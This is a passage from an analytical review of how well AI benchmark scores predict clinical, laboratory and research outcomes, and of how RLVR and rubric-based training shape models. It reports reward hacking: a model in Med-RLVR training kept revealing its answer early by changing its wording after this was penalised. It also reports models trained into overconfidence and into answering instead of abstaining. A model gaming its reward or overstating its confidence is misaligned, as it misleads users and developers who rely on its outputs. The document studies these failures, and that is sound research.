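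Scores on both benchmarks therefore predicted which group of systems clinicians would prefer on questions that doctors really ask. This is better evidence of predictive validity than most benchmarks have, but it covers only five systems in two groups. On MedQA, Claude led OpenEvidence by 0.6 points, or three questions, which is well within sampling error, so their order could easily have been reversed. The top-scoring general model also differed between the two benchmarks.

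Both companies criticised the study. OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and demanded a retraction, according to JMIR. The choice of questions may also have helped the general models, because doctors had put these questions to a general chatbot and may take others, such as those that need a recent citation, to a specialised tool. The clinicians rated only the text of the answers, as the academic physicians in Nigeria did, so the ratings don't show whether a doctor who read an answer would have treated a patient better.

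### Harmful recommendations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of harmful advice, ranked the two kinds of system in the opposite order. Its benchmark contains 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases on how far the benefit of each outweighed its harm, and on how badly a patient could suffer if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it.

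Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%, so even the worst system was safer than no care. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A multiple-choice exam can't detect this kind of error, because the right action is listed among the options.

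Four clinical tools that search the medical literature had the lowest rates of severe error. They also beat the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best open general model, on a combined measure of harmful and missing advice. These results differ from those of the *Nature Medicine* study, possibly because the products, versions or prompts were different. Prompts that asked for more complete advice improved the general models' results and worsened the clinical tools', although the clinical tools stayed ahead. Still, a hospital choosing by MedQA or HealthBench score would have preferred the general models, even though the clinical tools did better on this measure of harm.

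The first version of the study, from December 2025, compared the safety of 31 models' advice with their scores on existing tests of general ability and medical knowledge. The correlations were 0.61 to 0.64, so models with higher scores tend to give safer advice, but the scores account for only about 40% of the variation in safety. The safety measure is itself a benchmark, because experts judged the potential for harm and no patient followed the advice.

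Wu and colleagues also tested whether doctors benefit from a model's help. In a randomized trial, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, two with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any tool they liked. Unlike the Nigerian health workers, they wrote better plans when they could use AI, but their plans were worse than those of leading models working alone. The doctors often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and plans that included those suggestions would have been better than both the doctors' plans and the model's own. Doctors who used the model exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case, and those who exchanged more did not write better plans.

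## Whether scores predict results in research and the laboratory

In the clinical studies, accurate models often did little to help the people who used them. Science needs similar evidence on four outcomes: whether a model can answer a closed question, complete an open-ended part of a research project, help a person at the laboratory bench, or produce a new result that others can check. Most science benchmarks test the first, but people cite the scores as evidence about the other three.

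### Olympiad problems and research tasks

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI benchmark that combines closed questions with open research tasks. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote 100 short-answer problems, such as finding the point where a small mass stays at rest relative to two larger masses that orbit each other. Scientists wrote the 60 research tasks, each meant to take a specialist at least three to five hours. One task is to explain why chemists make a certain conducting polymer in two stages, how the second stage works, and what determines the polymer's conductivity.

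The launch scores in the table are from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. The later scores are from Wizwand's *Scientific olympiad problem solving on FrontierScience Olympiad* and its companion page on the research tasks. Both Wizwand pages collect results from several sources, so test settings may differ.

| System | Date of scores | Olympiad | Research |
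|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | December 2025 | 12% | under 1% |
| Grok 4 | December 2025 | 66% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 71% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 77% | 20% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | May 2026 | 74% | 33% |
| Argus-35B-A3B, agents in parallel | May 2026 | 80% | 25% |

The four December models rank in the same order on the olympiad and research tasks, so olympiad scores separate weak models from strong ones. Among the May models, the best on research tasks has the second-lowest olympiad score. With 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6 points, so some of the difference in ranking may be due to chance.

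GPT-5.2's drop from 77% to 25% is partly due to the marking. Olympiad answers only have to match the key, but research answers need at least 7 points on a rubric to pass. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria and a model meets each of them 54% of the time, independently. It would average 5.4 points but pass only 25% of the tasks. If research tasks were scored by average points, the drop would then be from 77% to 54%. The average would be lower if the model did very well on some tasks and very badly on others, so it can't be calculated from the pass rate alone. But the threshold can't account for the whole gap, because a model that met each criterion 77% of the time would pass 82% of the tasks.

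The writers also discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's internal models handled well, so both scores depend on how strict that filter was. The gap is fair evidence that a model can solve most olympiad problems and still miss much of what specialists want from a research answer. Because no scientists took the test, it doesn't show how far models fall short of scientists, who might also fail many tasks outside their own specialty.

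Marking can even create most of a model's apparent weakness. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six benchmarks of closed questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32% on one of them, CritPt, a set of 70 advanced physics challenges. The auditors worked out their own answers to 56 of the challenges, and the model scored 83% on those before anyone repaired a question.

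Their result for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model had about 95 right answers before the audit and 92 after, so the rise comes almost entirely from removing questions. The auditors had good reason to remove faulty questions, but they checked only those the model had failed, which favours the model. A similar audit of FrontierScience's research tasks would show how much of the low pass rate comes from faults in the rubrics.

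### Question scores and discovery projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to questions with their results on whole projects. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics listed 43 common research scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and collected 1,125 questions about them. They also set up eight projects that draw on the same scenarios. In each project, the model proposes candidates, a program scores them by simulation or calculation, and the best go forward to the next round. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but 60% to 75% on the scenario questions, depending on the field.

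Scores on the questions often matched results on the projects. The top models did well on questions about molecular properties and at optimising organic molecules. They did badly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most failed to beat a standard search algorithm on a related physics problem.

Two projects did not fit this pattern. No model did well on questions about metal complexes, such as those that required predicting oxidation states. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the most polarisable complex among 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals. Random picks would do this less than once in 10,000 attempts. The reverse happened in retrosynthesis, where a chemist works backwards from a target molecule to a way of making it. GPT-5 answered 85% of the retrosynthesis questions correctly, but in the project the older GPT-4o did best, and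 the models often proposed invalid molecules or reactions and did no better than traditional software.

The structure of the projects may explain both exceptions. A search that returns a score after every round lets a model correct for weak knowledge, while a synthesis fails if any step does. If each step is right 85% of the time, all six steps of a route are right only 38% of the time. The study covers eight projects, one search method and no physical experiments, so it can't give a general figure for how well question scores predict discovery, but it does show that they can underestimate or overestimate a model's performance on a project.

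Newer models' scores differ far more on research workflows than on question sets. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, has 70 computing tasks drawn from scientists' own work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's scores on this benchmark and on two question sets.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Terminal-Bench-Science |
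|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | – | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

The models' scores span 3.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 43 points on the workflows. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 have the same GPQA score, but Fable 5.1 completed far more of the workflows. The correlation between GPQA and workflow scores is 0.66, and it falls to 0.08 without GPT-6 Astra. Astra did best on the workflows but has the lowest score of the four models listed for Humanity's Last Exam. Five models are too few to establish a correlation, and OpenAI chose which benchmarks to publish. Still, a laboratory that picked an assistant by its score on either question set could easily have picked the wrong one.

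Even strong models rarely complete a long workflow without an error. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on another AI system, gives results for FrontierResearchBench, which requires an agent to deliver code, data, figures and a written report that agree with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on 20.6% of the tasks. A task counts as failed if any requirement is unmet, so the other 79% may include work that a scientist could finish quickly.

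### Laboratory tasks on paper

Biologists need help with many smaller jobs, such as finding a result in the literature or working out why an experiment failed. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,900 such tasks. It was written to replace LAB-Bench, on which models had come close to the maximum score in several categories. LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions and supplied the relevant figure or DNA sequence, whereas LABBench2 requires models to write their own answers and often to find the material first. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task.

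Models answered questions about figures well when given the image, less well when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper themselves. They also struggled to extract records from specialised databases and to handle long DNA sequences exactly, though software tools helped a great deal with the sequences.

Some of the marking is unusually direct. When a model designs primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch for copying, a program simulates the copying reaction and checks that the design works. Any valid design earns the point, even if an expert would have chosen a different one. But nobody carries out the plans in a laboratory, and only 14 of the tasks ask for a complete cloning plan. Figures from published papers are also tidier than daily laboratory data. Partly for this reason, in November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks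 that use raw experimental data (OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*).

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether agents can choose the next experiment. The benchmark, which comes from the company Gamow Labs and is unrelated to LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. In each task, an agent sees what the laboratory knew at the time and has to commit to a next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. However, the criteria are based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose points for choosing a different experiment that would have worked equally well.

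### A trial with novices at the bench

The best evidence on whether models help people in the laboratory comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

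The participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

| Outcome | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
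| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cell culture, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the main outcome was not significant (p = 0.76), but the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Its designers had expected about 19% of participants to finish without models and 40% to finish with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

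The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The difference in cell culture was not quite significant among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those with good attendance (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four tasks after basic pipetting, a larger share of the model group reached the step. An analysis planned after the data were in estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with a model (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Because there were several secondary comparisons, one significant p-value among them is weak evidence.

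Hong and colleagues had selected the models for their high scores on benchmarks of laboratory protocols, virology and cloning. Experts and experienced forecasters overestimated the models' benefit, predicting that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The trial therefore gives reason not to infer practical help from such scores. It doesn't test whether higher-scoring models help more, because participants could switch freely among models.

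People in the Oxford trial often failed to draw out or use the information the models could provide, whereas in the laboratory trial the models' advice was often wrong. Participants struggled with cloning because the models gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Models had by then scored very well on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice cloning questions, but they showed the same weakness on LABBench2, which came out after the trial and requires exact sequences. In this case, the more realistic benchmark matched the laboratory results better.

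The trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, so its results may not apply to scientists using current ones. A trained biologist would be more likely to notice a wrong reagent. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis of the participants' transcripts by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. For example, they recommended the correct DNA fragments where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. Better advice should help, but only another trial could show whether more novices would finish. Both groups in the original trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

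### New results in mathematics and experimental science

Models have also helped produce new results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof, from OpenAI, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, where the best previous bound was 240.

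Saturated question sets could not have identified the models that produced these results. Astra scores only 0.7 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond and is already close to the highest score that errors in the answer key allow, so even a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could score only slightly higher. Harder questions help only for a while, and Astra already scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) points out that the answers to such problems are known when the benchmark is built. Solving an open problem requires finding an approach without knowing that one exists, and may require sustaining it through a very long argument.

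Success with proofs need not carry over to experimental science. A computer can check definitively whether a proof is valid, so a model can revise a failed argument many times. An experiment may take weeks, use up scarce material and give an ambiguous result. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) simulated these conditions with a year of experiments in four greenhouse compartments. Three low-cost models did clearly worse than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. The models planted in two synchronised batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. Stronger models might plan better.

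Models have had some success with real experiments too. GPT-5 devised changes that made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). One success that a developer chose to publish doesn't show how often a model's suggestions work. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that progress had been most visible in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check ideas without physical experiments.

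## Training on questions with a known answer

The clinical and laboratory studies compared models' scores with their results elsewhere. The fifth premise requires that a higher score still mean better work after a developer has trained the model to raise that score, and these studies can't show whether it does. RLVR is the simplest case to examine because it rewards answers that match a key, which is also how a multiple-choice benchmark is scored.

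### How one question changes the model

Take MedQA's question about the man with pain on urination, whose four options include chlamydia. The training program has the model answer it several times, say eight, and each answer is a passage of reasoning that ends in a choice. Suppose two of the eight choose chlamydia. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The most popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with its group:

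advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The right answers have an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the wrong ones have an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The program then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, none differs from the average and the question has no effect on the model. *MedVLThinker* (2025) applies the same procedure, also with eight samples, to questions about medical images.

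The advantage applies to the whole answer, regardless of how good its reasoning is. An answer that correctly explains the negative urine culture gets +1.73, and so does one that wrongly cites the man's diabetes as the cause and then reaches chlamydia by luck. Blind guessing among four options also gets two out of eight answers right on average, and it gets at least one right 90% of the time.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, express the chance of a right answer after flawed reasoning as

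(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the model's tendency to favour the right option even when its reasoning is flawed, for example because the other options are implausible. Adding options reduces only the second term. To reduce the first, the wrong options have to be more tempting.

A language model and then human reviewers judged the reasoning in 200 pairs of answers to MedQA questions, and found that 26% of answers had the right choice but flawed reasoning. The two models in the study scored 47% and 59% on MedQA before training. If the 26% is a share of all answers, as the paper's definition implies, nearly half of the rewarded answers had flawed reasoning. The 26% fell to 11% when the researchers replaced weak wrong options with ones the model tended to choose.

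Further training doesn't necessarily correct such reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tracked the quality of reasoning in correct answers over the course of training. For some questions the reasoning improved early, but for many of the hardest it stayed poor.

### Medical models trained on exam questions

In an early medical example, *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no instruction training, on MedQA's 10,178 training questions, using an older method related to GRPO. On MedQA's test questions, the model did about as well as a copy given ordinary supervised training on the keyed answers. It scored about 8 points higher than that copy on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice set that neither had trained on. The supervised copy answered without writing out any reasoning, so the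 8 points may reflect the benefit of reasoning before answering as much as the training method.

During training the model also began to state its answer at the start of its reasoning and justify it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues penalised this, but the model then revealed its answer early using different wording.

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaMed, which is larger and was more successful. AlphaMed comes in two sizes, built on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and was trained on 19,178 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. Guo and colleagues trained two models on MedQA alone, with the original options, as a baseline for their own method. The table gives each model's change from its base model in percentage points. MedXpertQA is a set of expert-level medical questions.

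| Model | MedQA (trained on) | MMLU-Pro, medical questions | MedXpertQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed, from Llama 3.1 8B | +17.5 | +7.9 | +9.1 | +5.2 |
| AlphaMed, from Llama 3.1 70B | +9.1 | +5.1 | +11.2 | +2.4 |
| Guo and colleagues' baseline, from Llama 3.1 8B | +3.1 | −1.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Guo and colleagues' baseline, from Qwen2 7B | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.7 | +3.0 |

AlphaMed improved on exams it had not trained on, which is good evidence that it did more than memorise its training questions. The larger model improved more on MedXpertQA than on MedQA, and its score on GPQA's medical questions rose by 22 points.

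But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The first and third rows show results for the same starting model, with nearly the same initial MedQA score (58.7% and 59.1%), yet the gain was 17.5 points in one case and 3.1 in the other. The amount of data doesn't explain this, since Liu and colleagues report a gain of up to 15.5 points on MedQA from only 1,200 questions. Differences in training settings or in how the programs read answers are more likely causes.

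Some of AlphaMed's gain may come from writing out its reasoning in the required form. In the same results table, an instruction to reason step by step raised the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA's medical questions from 42.6% to 52.6%. That 10-point increase is two-thirds of the smaller AlphaMed's gain on those questions, although the same instruction added only 1 to 2 points for larger Qwen models.

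Formatting may also have contributed. When Liu and colleagues sorted the training questions by difficulty, they had Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Their counts imply that it got about 41% of MedQA's training questions right, but it scored 59% on the test questions. Both sets come from the same exams, so the grading program may have failed to read many of the boxed answers. Training would correct that without adding medical knowledge.

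Part of what a model learns is also specific to the exam format, which offers answer options that a patient's question does not. Guo and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same MMLU-Pro questions with different numbers of options. On ten-option test questions, the copy trained with ten options scored 58.6% and the copy trained with two scored 52.4%. Across all the combinations they tried, models did best when the number of options in training matched the number in the test.

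The exam-trained models offer little evidence about open answers or clinical tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested AlphaMed only on closed questions, and Zhang and colleagues list the same limitation. The closest evidence comes from *ResidencyRL* (2026), whose model trained in simulated clinics rather than on exam questions. On an outside test of simulated consultations, its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.8% when it had to write its own diagnosis, and from 82.4% to 84.0% when it could choose from options. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, but the larger gain on written diagnoses suggests that practice at gathering information may help most when there are no options to choose from.

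### Chemistry and general science

Rewards are harder to earn by guessing in chemistry, because the answer can be a molecule rather than a letter. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) introduced ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters that learned to design, complete and modify molecules and to plan their synthesis. Its training alternated between RLVR and imitating successful reasoning. Ether0 can solve chemical problems that models without such reasoning often can't. But its developers don't expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry tasks, such as generating crystal structures, because nearly all its training was on organic molecules.

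Training on one kind of question may not help with others. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on combining several paragraphs. The model's accuracy on such questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its average accuracy on six other sets, including GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%. AlphaMed's result on GPQA's medical questions was much better, perhaps because those questions resemble medical exams in subject and format.

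### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores rise during RLVR because the model learns from being told which answers are right. They replaced the correct rewards with poor or meaningless ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

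| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance (each answer had a 50% probability of reward) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. Whatever produced the 21-point gain was already in the model. A developer who trained only on correct rewards would have seen a 29-point gain and might have concluded that the training had taught the model to reason.

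Shao and colleagues partly attribute the gains from spurious rewards to the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, and it was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and a rise to 100% about 11.5. On that assumption, the increase in code writing could account for at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

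Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction even though their advantages average out to zero. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, one update can raise the probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tended to write.

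Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer set. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the results worse. The original experiment's results also suggest contamination. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition, but on the 2025 competition, which took place after the models' knowledge cutoffs, all rewards except correct ones changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

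*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation. Yan, Li and colleagues traced the retrieval of memorised answers to a few middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report them in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculate that the direct effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything. They also cite researchers who found that random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the starting scores in several such studies, including that of Shao and colleagues. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few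 worked examples, which requires no training.

These experiments all used mathematics, so they don't show how much of a medical model's gain is spurious. AlphaMed's gains are somewhat more credible because it started from Llama, a family in which Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards mostly failed. Training a second copy of a medical model with random rewards would test directly how much of the gain remains.

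### New ability or better use of existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR ever gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises pass@1 to 60% but the model still fails the problems it couldn't solve in many attempts before training, it has become more reliable but can't solve anything new.

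*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern and concluded that the original model's abilities limit the trained model's. The way GRPO works may explain this, because when a model never solves a problem, every answer gets the same reward of zero and the problem has no effect on training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard RLVR but argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can move the limit. Wu and colleagues also report that training with correct rewards took Qwen beyond the original model's limit on their fresh arithmetic problems. The limit therefore seems to depend on the training problems and methods rather than on reinforcement learning itself.

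Pass@k can hardly settle the question in medicine, because blind guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@16 of 99%. AlphaMed provides indirect evidence that existing ability matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained one version only on questions that Llama 3.1 8B already answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. This version still matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model with much more elaborate training, on several exams. They take this as a warning that high scores on these exams may not reflect real reasoning.

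Training can be valuable even if it only helps a model use abilities it already has. A patient usually gets one answer, so a model that is right 60% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 5% of the time. But such training can't supply knowledge of a drug interaction that the model never learned.

Training on questions with a known answer also does not guarantee that the written reasoning explains the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks and measured how much its answers depended on the reasoning it wrote. This dependence fell in 19 tasks and was close to zero in 18 by the end of training. It tended to increase only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

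### Confidence and willingness to say "I don't know"

A right-or-wrong reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, so guessing always pays. Damani and colleagues measured the effect on confidence by asking their models to state how likely each answer was to be right. They also trained a version with the reward

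c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence earns −0.27 on average and admitting to 30% earns 0.09. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
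|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary RLVR, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% in both settings, as happens when a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer. On HotpotQA, the error fell only because more answers were right. The harm is clearer on the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed and the error grew. The model's confidence would not have helped a user decide which answers to check.

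Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed the same tendency in Qwen3-8B, measuring confidence as the probability the model assigned to its own answers. During mathematics training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and overconfidence increased. They attribute this to the reward, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct answer. But the reward is equally high when the model spreads its probability over several correct answers, so it permits this concentration without requiring it. In their tests, the combined reward of Damani and colleagues improved calibration but reduced accuracy somewhat. Separate rewards for the answer and the stated confidence cut the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and kept the accuracy gain of ordinary training.

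RLVR can also nearly eliminate refusals. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics and then gave them questions with no answer, such as a problem with a necessary number removed. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, Llama 3.1 8B did so for at most 1% of the questions in each of three sets. When the researchers replaced a tenth of its training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the rate rose to 70–79%. One of the sets contained factual questions, so the effect extended beyond mathematics. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by at most 5 points on four of the five test sets and by up to 10 on the smallest.

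Medical questions often lack information that the answer depends on. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog and knows the dose per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Their benchmark has 20 sets of questions, including a version of GPQA with the necessary context removed. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often than the models they were built from. Both had learned mainly by imitating written reasoning, so this result doesn't directly measure the effect of RLVR. But the researchers also tested another model after each stage of its training, and the RLVR stage made it abstain less often. On MediQ, a medical set in which the model may need more information about the patient, some models almost never abstained when they should have. Users in the Oxford trial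 often left out symptoms, so failing to abstain could lead directly to bad advice.

Li and Gu (2026) found in *AbstentionOPSD* that a model's reasoning trace often identifies what a question is missing, but the model then invents an assumption and answers anyway. Ten small training updates on one unanswerable arithmetic problem made Qwen3 models abstain more appropriately on seven benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science. If so little training can restore abstention, RLVR had probably suppressed the ability rather than destroyed it.

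Evidence on false statements is more mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which reinforcement learning alone increased them, but supervised training followed by RLVR could reduce them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that adding a reward for factual accuracy to a medical model's training roughly halved the rates of refuted and uncertain claims in its answers. The model scored 65.1 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for a version without that training, so choosing between them by score would have meant picking the one that made more false claims.

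## Training on rubric scores

Most questions from patients and researchers have no answer key, so developers can't use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a model on them. They can instead use a rubric score as the reward, which is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. A grader's mistakes matter more in training than on a benchmark, where a lenient grader raises every score somewhat. A model trained on the grader's scores becomes more likely to repeat whatever the grader overrates, so the errors can grow as training goes on.

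### From a checklist to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Qwen then wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them against these criteria, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average of the 16, as in RLVR. RLVR is the simplest case of this method, where the only criterion is that the answer matches the key.

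The researchers calculated the reward in two ways. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged the answer on each criterion, and a program combined the verdicts into a weighted score (1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall). In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall. Training on it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% and GPQA Diamond accuracy by up to 7%, compared with training on marks that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain on an accuracy of 35% would be about 2.5 percentage points.

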